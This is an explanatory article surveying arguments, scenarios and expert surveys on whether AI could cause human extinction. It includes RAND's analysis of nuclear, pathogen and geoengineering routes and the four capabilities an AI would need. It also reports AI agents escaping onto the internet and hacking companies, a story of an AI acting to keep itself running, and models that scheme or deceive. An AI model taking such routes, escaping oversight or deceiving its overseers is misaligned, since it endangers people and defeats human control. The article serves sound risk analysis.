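The answer depends heavily on the two steps that Carlsmith put at 40%: the difficulty of building safe systems and the chance that failures grow until they cannot be corrected. The product rises to 20.6% if both are 80% and falls to 0.3% if both are 10%, so two people who agree on the other four steps could reach estimates that differ by a factor of 64. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, his result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

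By contrast, raising the first probability from 65% to 100% only lifts the product to 7.9%. But anyone who raises the first probability should probably raise the third as well. Carlsmith was somewhat optimistic about safe design partly because researchers would have up to 50 years to work on it, and they will have less time if the systems arrive decades before 2070.

Yudkowsky and others object that long chains of this kind bias the answer downwards. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the total. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have come true when they estimate the next one. Someone who pictured a world in which AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage might put the next step well above 40%. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the claims were false. For example,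 a company with no strong incentive to build a dangerous system might build one out of scientific curiosity.

Carlsmith accepts that last point and would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for it. He replies to the others that a short argument can hide its assumptions. Someone who gives a 50% chance of doom without showing the steps is also assuming something about incentives, safe design and human responses, but readers can't see what. He tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This is a weak check, because he was used to the longer version and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He also suspects that his estimate may be too high, because most of the people he discusses these questions with are already worried about AI, and because very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

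### Yudkowsky and Soares: extinction as the expected outcome

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in *The Problem*, which they wrote with Bensinger and others. They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level and is likely to continue quickly to superintelligence. In their view, a superintelligent system is very likely to behave as if it has goals, and those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. A system with the wrong goals that surpassed humans in science, economics and war would be lethal. If researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

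For comparison, Carlsmith's figures imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe once dangerous systems are feasible and companies have strong incentives to build them. He was considering weaker systems, which explains some of the gap. But he was also unsure whether safe design would be especially hard, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think today's methods would almost certainly fail. They don't say safe superintelligence is impossible, and they believe governments could still avert the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive response.

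Their argument is stronger because extinction is irreversible. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but as Grey and Segerie observe, nobody can learn from a failure that ends humanity. If tests on weaker systems are a poor guide to stronger ones, developers might not discover a fatal flaw until it causes such a failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is weakest where it moves from an AI having "the wrong goals" to everyone dying. A system's goals could be wrong in many ways, some of which might leave people alive. Carlsmith suggests that developers might remove a system's tendency to harm people directly, even if it still sought power in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires this partial success to be very unlikely, or too fragile to last as systems improve, and there is little direct evidence about either.

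Gowers had avoided their book, partly because he feared that it would oblige him to act. When he finally read it, he found it better than he had expected. He remains too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk, but that uncertainty and the high stakes led him to join the advisory panel of an institute for mathematical research on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can yet measure whether a piece of research lowers that probability.

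### Critch and Tsimerman's five kinds of extinction

Most writing about AI and extinction concentrates on systems with misaligned goals, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the institute that Gowers advises, consider a wider range of scenarios. They classify each scenario by whether anyone intends to kill and, if so, who, and they tell one story for each of the five possible answers.

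| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and elections. Solar panels replace farmland, and people starve. |
| States | Armies give control to drones with fixed "red lines", and border violations escalate into a world war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a pathogen. |
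| Individuals | People who want humanity to die out rehearse an attack with AI in simulated worlds. |
| AI itself | A social media system acts to keep itself running, obtains a more general AI and takes over with it. |

Only the last story depends on an AI system that intends to kill. In the stories about states and individuals, the machines could do exactly what their owners had asked. Refuting the argument about power-seeking AI would therefore not rule out AI contributing to extinction in some other way.

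Critch and Tsimerman define the five classes so that they cover every case, but this is not evidence of how probable any of them is. The stories also require a great deal to go wrong. In the first, people hand over both economic and political power before discovering that they need the farmland. That might happen, but they would have many chances to change course.

### What the sceptics deny

LeCun mainly disputes the claim that people would fail to stop a dangerous system. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract his reasoning from an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In their reconstruction, he expects developers to improve AI gradually and find countermeasures as they go. He also expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages from other AI systems, like spam filters, and breakthroughs to spread through the industry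 too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

Koçak and her co-authors compare LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that permanently safe superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. They agree about the current state of the technology and would both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun has three separate lines of argument, so his conclusion could still hold if one is wrong, whereas Yampolskiy's conclusion no longer follows if any of his premises is false.

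Events in 2026 give LeCun some support. Yudkowsky and his co-authors report that by March Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state, and that in April it announced a project to head off a cybersecurity crisis. This roughly matches the pattern of threat and countermeasure that LeCun expects. But they also report that agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in May and were breaking into other companies by July, before OpenAI gave a public account at the end of that month. People did regain control, but the episode makes it harder to assume that developers will notice problems promptly. LeCun's defensive assistants would also have to be trustworthy, so his solution requires some success with the alignment problem.

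The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman rejects the most ambitious form of the first claim. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that nobody has shown that AI can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people. Existing systems can improve parts of their own software, but he compares this to origin-of-life research, in which chemists have made many components of a cell but still cannot assemble a living one. Training optimises a system towards an objective that people have set, and he asks what the objective would have been for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. He expects major new ideas in AI to keep coming from people for the foreseeable future.

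He is sceptical even though he recognises what current models can do. He discusses OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which reportedly took as many as 10,000 agents. He also accepts that many of the hundreds of AI-generated results OpenAI released in October are correct. These results do not strictly refute him, because he distinguishes proving a theorem from creating the concepts that make it intelligible, but they leave his position resting on a narrower set of human abilities than a sceptic could have relied on two years ago.

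More importantly, Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on what Klainerman denies. A system could be dangerous if it surpassed people at hacking, strategy and persuasion, even if it never invented anything like calculus. It also wouldn't have to improve itself unaided, since companies are eager to supply the researchers, chips and electricity. Klainerman's objection is much stronger against predictions of a runaway intelligence explosion, and he is right that those who predict one have to explain how it would keep going.

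The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a new species. Narayanan was also among the critics who argued in 2023 that extinction was not an urgent priority. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in charge. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They expect people and organisations to keep control, with supervising AI becoming a growing share of human work. They therefore deny both the claim about superhuman capability and the claim that people would fail to stop a dangerous system. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that advanced AI would spread quickly, that its progress has no strict speed limit, and that control is not enough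 unless the systems are also aligned.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model should not count heavily against their view. A better test is whether organisations keep meaningful control as they hand more work to AI, and the incidents at OpenAI suggest that even a leading developer can lose control for a time. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not give probabilities. Carlsmith's median outcome was not a catastrophe either. A person could accept most of Narayanan and Kapoor's account and still put the risk at 5%, which would be very high for an event of this severity.

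Other critics object to how the argument is used. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) calls the existential-risk thesis an ideological distraction from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies, and claims that a speculative bubble has inflated the thesis. Like the charge against the executives who signed the 2023 statement, this criticism does not make any of the premises false; an investment bubble, for example, could burst without changing what the models can do.

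### What a theoretical case cannot supply

Researchers can use this kind of argument to work out what would have to be true for people to lose control, but not to estimate how often training produces a system that seeks power or how often developers would catch one. Carlsmith had to rely on his own judgement for those estimates, and he calls the resulting numbers unstable. Researchers who model nuclear winter also disagree widely, but they can measure how soot absorbs sunlight, while nobody has a comparable measurement for an AI system more capable than its makers.

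Researchers can turn some of the premises into questions that experiments can answer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's steps to more specific claims, for example that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system would need to know this to behave well only during testing. Researchers can look for that ability, and for attempts to gain power, in current models. They cannot test whether humanity would win a conflict with a system that nobody has built, so they have to work through detailed scenarios instead.

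## Worked scenarios: could an AI kill everyone by known means?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, is one of the few attempts to write down detailed scenarios for an AI catastrophe and check whether they would work. Four months later, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* still noted that most warnings about extinction were vague, and that few explained step by step how today's systems could come to threaten everyone.

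Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three started out sceptical. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. A single convincing scenario would refute this. They did not count lesser disasters, even the collapse of civilisation. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, which is the subject of most of the theoretical debate.

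The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a merely plausible scenario would not be enough. So failing to refute it is only weak evidence that people are safe.

### RAND's three routes

Vermeer's team considered three ways in which AI might start a nuclear war. A government could deliberately give AI a role in its launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, using political disinformation or false technical data. Or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons systems. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

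The main obstacle to killing everyone with nuclear weapons is physical. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they could not hit everyone directly. Vermeer writes that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. RAND's earlier assessment of nuclear war without AI involvement reached much the same conclusion.

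The team could not say whether engineered pathogens were likely to cause extinction, but they did not rule it out. They thought that engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find those people and kill them in some other way.

The third route was malicious geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate to do harm. The team did not think that faster warming from carbon dioxide would kill everyone, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Scientific American, releasing a smaller mass of these gases than the plastic people make each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of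 their hypothesis. The physics is clearer than for the other routes, but the team could not say what AI would contribute.

On any of these routes, they concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed
- the ability to keep operating with no people left to maintain it

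Vermeer expects an AI that lacked any of these to fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The items on the list can serve as warning signs, and some are closer to happening than others. Vermeer notes that developers are already building more autonomous systems and have observed AI that can scheme and deceive. Running power stations and data centres without people would require a great many capable robots, which would be hard to build unnoticed.

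The first requirement is the most debatable. Much of the theoretical argument is about an AI that kills people as a side effect of pursuing something else. The team thought extinction by these three routes was implausible unless someone intended it, partly because geoengineering on the necessary scale would have to be hidden from human observers. That is reasonable as long as people can still intervene. An AI that had already taken control would not need to hide its factories, and it could make the planet uninhabitable without wanting anyone to die.

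Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that they should not give up those benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance, all of which would help whether or not AI caused the catastrophe. He also supports research on AI safety.

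These measures seem sensible, but his case against a shutdown does not follow from the scenarios. The team did not estimate the probability of extinction, and a temporary pause would only delay the benefits. Someone who valued those benefits highly could still want a pause if they thought the risk was large enough.

### Why survivors matter

A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The table shows how close to 100% the death toll would have to come to cause extinction.

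| Share of people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

A disease can only kill the people who catch it, so whether anyone survives could depend more on isolation than on lethality. If one person in a thousand avoided infection, eight million people would survive even a disease that was always fatal.

An AI would also have to kill the last survivors while the economy collapsed. The Sociable reports that the RAND team expected that after enough deaths the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that still needed human engineers would therefore probably stop working before it reached the last isolated communities.

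The team still did not rule out extinction, for two reasons. First, several disasters could happen together, so no single one would have to kill nearly everybody. Second, a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. For example, a supereruption might kill everyone in a population of a few thousand, though a population of eight billion could survive it.

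Survivors might also be too scattered to help each other. If one person in 10,000 lived everywhere, about 800,000 people would survive worldwide, but a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average. These survivors would be in a much worse position than 800,000 people on one island.

### Routes that nobody has listed

Critics replied that the study gave no reason why a more capable AI should limit itself to three methods that people already know about. They were not reassured by the study's approach, which required people to guess the plans of something far cleverer than themselves.

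A defender of the study answered that even a very clever AI would have a limited set of tools for causing mass extinction, and that critics who believe in another route should describe it. This is a fair demand, because nobody can work out how long an unspecified plan would take, whether people would notice it, or what would stop it. No evidence could count against such a plan either, so people could use it to justify any level of fear.

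But the demand does not justify concluding that extinction would be hard for any AI. A list of known routes can show that certain plans would face serious obstacles, but not that the list is complete. A 1930 list of every known way to destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb. Human scientists are still identifying new possible catastrophes, and in 2024 they warned about mirror bacteria.

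The critics also objected, without relying on unknown technology, that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might likewise take control by frightening or deceiving people, and could then take its time over anything else. The defender thought this objection unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. That is true, but a permanent loss of control would already be an existential catastrophe, and it could make later extinction much easier to bring about.

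### Counting the same deaths twice

In RAND's scenarios, AI would kill people through other threats, which again raises the risk of double counting. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* lists AI-assisted biological weapons as one way AI might cause extinction, and a biosecurity researcher could count the same attack as a pandemic.

War presents the same difficulty. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how an AI arms race between two nuclear states could make a first strike more likely. A change in cybersecurity could do the same if it made one state better at protecting its own intelligence or obtaining its rival's.

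An example with invented numbers shows how much the method of counting risks matters. Suppose that, without AI, there is a 2% chance this century of an engineered pandemic that kills 800 million people, and that help from AI raises the chance to 3%. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that an AI outside human control kills 800 million people in some other way. Assume that at most one of these disasters happens. Each percentage point then adds eight million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability).

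| Where the AI-assisted pandemic goes | Expected deaths under AI | Expected deaths under biology | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 16 million | 16 million | 32 million |
| Under biology | 8 million | 24 million | 32 million |
| Under both | 16 million | 24 million | 40 million |

The correct total is 32 million. AI and biology look equally dangerous in the first row, while biology looks three times as dangerous as AI in the second, although both rows describe the same risks. The last row shows what a reader would get by adding an AI researcher's figure to a biosecurity researcher's.

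No fact can settle which of the first two rows is right, because the extra deaths require both the AI and the pathogen. Removing AI would save 16 million expected lives and removing engineered pathogens would save 24 million, but removing both would save only 32 million, because either step alone would prevent the same eight million deaths. For deciding where to spend money, it is more useful to estimate how much each measure would reduce total expected deaths. That estimate should also include anything AI does to reduce the other threats, such as detecting outbreaks earlier.

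*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay, estimates the risk of existential catastrophe if someone develops artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI, by 2070. It gives a 5.7% chance of a catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one through other routes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI had made more likely. Some catastrophes could fit either group. If a power-seeking AI damaged people's ability to tell what was true and this led to a nuclear war, the essay's model would count the war as loss of control. The nearly even split therefore depends partly on the rule for classifying such cases, and a different rule would change the split but not the 11.7% total. Forecasters who divide the total risk between AI and other causes need a similar rule.

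### How much AI helps people now

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much AI improves a person's ability to do something dangerous. The example above assumed a figure for uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

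Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily have produced. The AI group did better in the cell culture task, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

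The AI models often gave wrong answers in the task that required detailed analysis, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more were not measurably more successful in the cell culture task, and the AI group became less convinced during the study that AI was helping them.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models on novices, but it was too small to exclude a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. They warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

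A 1.4-fold improvement at the laboratory bench does not mean that a pandemic becomes 1.4 times as likely. The pooled estimate for completing the core tasks was a 1.3-fold improvement, with an upper limit of about 2.4. If novices accounted for a tenth of the risk of an engineered pandemic, and AI helped them only with these tasks, the total risk would rise by about 3%, or about 14% at the upper limit. The increase would be larger if AI also helped experts, or if newer models helped novices more.

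Newer models are much more capable, and developers judge them against their own thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, the lower threshold, at which it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had not reached CB-2, at which it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. CB-2 matters more for extinction, because no known natural disease seems capable of killing everyone.

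Two months later Anthropic tested the successor, Mythos 5.2, by having teams use it on difficult research problems. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In each of two exercises, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake small variations on existing work for new ideas. It seems to be a powerful research assistant with poor scientific judgement, which fits Anthropic's view that it has not replaced the experts.

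Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2. However, he wants Anthropic to explain what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised this threshold in August. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks that is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at nothing else. RAND's study has much the same weakness, since a model might make novel weapons easier to develop in a way that the test does not cover.

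Once a model has reached CB-1, the risk depends heavily on its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable because it has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because it had been stopping too much harmless work, but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, ending in April 2026.

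In September Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that the researchers had used the models to develop such weapons, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's. The difference matters because much of the same research can serve medicine or a weapons programme. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from snake venom.

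Sophisticated users can exploit this ambiguity to make dangerous work look routine. Anthropic also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such programmes can employ trained scientists, who are better able than Hong's novices to recognise a model's mistakes and use its correct answers.

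## What AI researchers say when asked

Nobody can observe how a future AI system will behave, so many people have turned to surveys of AI researchers and developers. The answers are good evidence of what these people believe, but weaker evidence about the risk itself, and they vary a great deal depending on the question asked.

### The 2023 survey behind the 5% figure

The most widely quoted figure comes from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in major AI conferences and journals. One of their questions was how likely it was that future advances in AI would end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large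 language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and it sets no time limit. Quoting the median as "a 5% chance of extinction" leaves out disempowerment.

The mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%, but without the two highest answers the mean would be 5.4%. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean is more useful to someone who wants a single probability and trusts every respondent equally. Neither figure shows how much the researchers disagreed.

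Grace and her colleagues also tried different wordings. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each respondent randomly received one version, so the group answering each was smaller but still an unbiased sample of the whole. When the question named people's inability to control future AI systems as the cause, the median rose to 10%. The two medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe and can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent. But naming a cause apparently doubled the typical answer, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate in mind.

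Some researchers objected to the survey's approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited, and he declined after reading the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from the point of view of people who already fear extinction. Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not all researchers believe. This objection doesn't apply to the question that produced the 5% figure, because a researcher who thought such machines impossible could answer zero. However, people who had never considered the matter also had to give a number.

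Only about 14% of those invited took part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate researchers' concern. The previous survey had a 17% response rate, and one of its organisers argued in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that any such effect was probably small. The invitation had not mentioned AI risk, and a check on the 2016 survey had found that respondents and non-respondents were demographically similar. This is only partly reassuring, because people of the same age and nationality can hold opposite views about AI.

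Self-selection can affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked an adapted version of the same question before the event began, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The wording and the date also differed, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are unlikely to represent any wider group.

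### Why only 3% named extinction

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London (UCL), argue against asking AI researchers for probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They say it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Their survey, in June and July 2024, instead asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 researchers in the final sample, 3,718 wrote an answer, and only about 3% named existential risk.

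The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* ranks existential risk sixteenth in the full list, which Karanam compiled after reading thousands of the answers. The list has separate entries for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), which overlap with the subject of Grace's question. Together with existential risk, they total about 10%, or somewhat less if the team put some answers into more than one category.

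Both surveys can be right, because they measured different things. In principle, every researcher could answer "5%" to Grace's question about the chance of an existential catastrophe, and none would have to name extinction in reply to UCL's. They might worry more about misinformation, which is already doing harm. Researchers can also have serious worries about AI without being gloomy about it overall. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, and they cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

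The UCL result is good evidence that extinction does not dominate most researchers' thinking, but only weak evidence that they consider it negligible, because a question about the single greatest worry favours familiar, likely harms. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but the answers don't support a conclusion that strong. Non-response is also a worse problem in their survey than in Grace's. They invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The final sample of 4,260 was about 4.3% of those invited.

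Both surveys predate the advances in AI agents during 2025, and many respondents may have changed their minds since.

### What divides the experts

Field (2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*) asked 111 AI experts which arguments they accepted, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always turn it off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other cluster expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and gave safety research a higher priority. Carlsmith and his critics disagree over much the same questions.

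Many of the experts did not know the arguments well. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, and it is central to the case for worrying about AI. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field infers that clearer explanations of AI safety are needed. But the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

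Field's survey had a small sample and a 10% response rate, and most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship programme where Field worked. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A campaigner on either side could easily mislead readers by quoting only one of these figures.

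Long interviews are a better way to find out why people disagree. In one series, 25 leading researchers from frontier developers and universities discussed what would happen if AI systems automated AI research, and disagreed about whether this would cause an intelligence explosion. The interviewers sought a range of opinions and chose people who worked at frontier companies or had published on self-improving AI, so the interviews aren't useful for estimating how many researchers hold each view.

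### The Delphi study and its lower bar for catastrophe

In June 2026 a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a more structured attempt to collect expert opinion. The team questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and can then revise their own. This helps remove disagreements that come from misreading a definition, and makes it harder for famous participants to sway the rest.

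The experts considered 24 risks, including false information, unemployment and AI-enabled weapons. They estimated how likely each was to cause different levels of harm over the next five years, the highest being "catastrophic". They gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and organisations carried on as before. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. Even with reasonable, cost-effective precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

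These numbers refer to far smaller disasters than Grace's 5% does, though they look much more alarming. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, whereas forecasting studies often set the threshold at a tenth of humanity, which is 800 times higher. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 would have qualified on the financial measure. An expert could give a 20% chance of catastrophe in this sense and a near-zero chance of extinction without contradiction.

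Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes in their definition may not be equally severe, since a permanent dictatorship might be much worse than a million deaths. They also warn that small changes to the definition could move some risks across the 10% threshold. The study is therefore more useful for comparing the 24 risks with each other than for judging how large any of them is.

MIT Sloan reports the researchers' warning that the risk categories overlap and should not be added up into a single total. A biological attack with AI's help, for example, could count both as a weapons risk and as a dangerous capability. It would therefore be wrong to treat the 18 risks as independent, give each exactly a 10% chance, and conclude that the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85%.

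More recent surveys have focused on what people want done. Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Researchers could want that for many reasons, including cyberattacks and lost jobs, so the result does not show how likely they think extinction is.

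The American public also seems worried. In an October 2025 YouGov poll described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. A year later, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that a similar majority thought AI was developing too quickly.

### The warnings of September 2026

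On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026) criticised him in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* for not explaining what people should do about it.

Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans". A BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) puts this within the next decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic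 futures, gave no number in an essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), but he thought a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible" unless people acted.

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and then AI safety at a US government institute, gave his warning as he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote on 9 September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His main reason was that AI systems might soon automate AI research.

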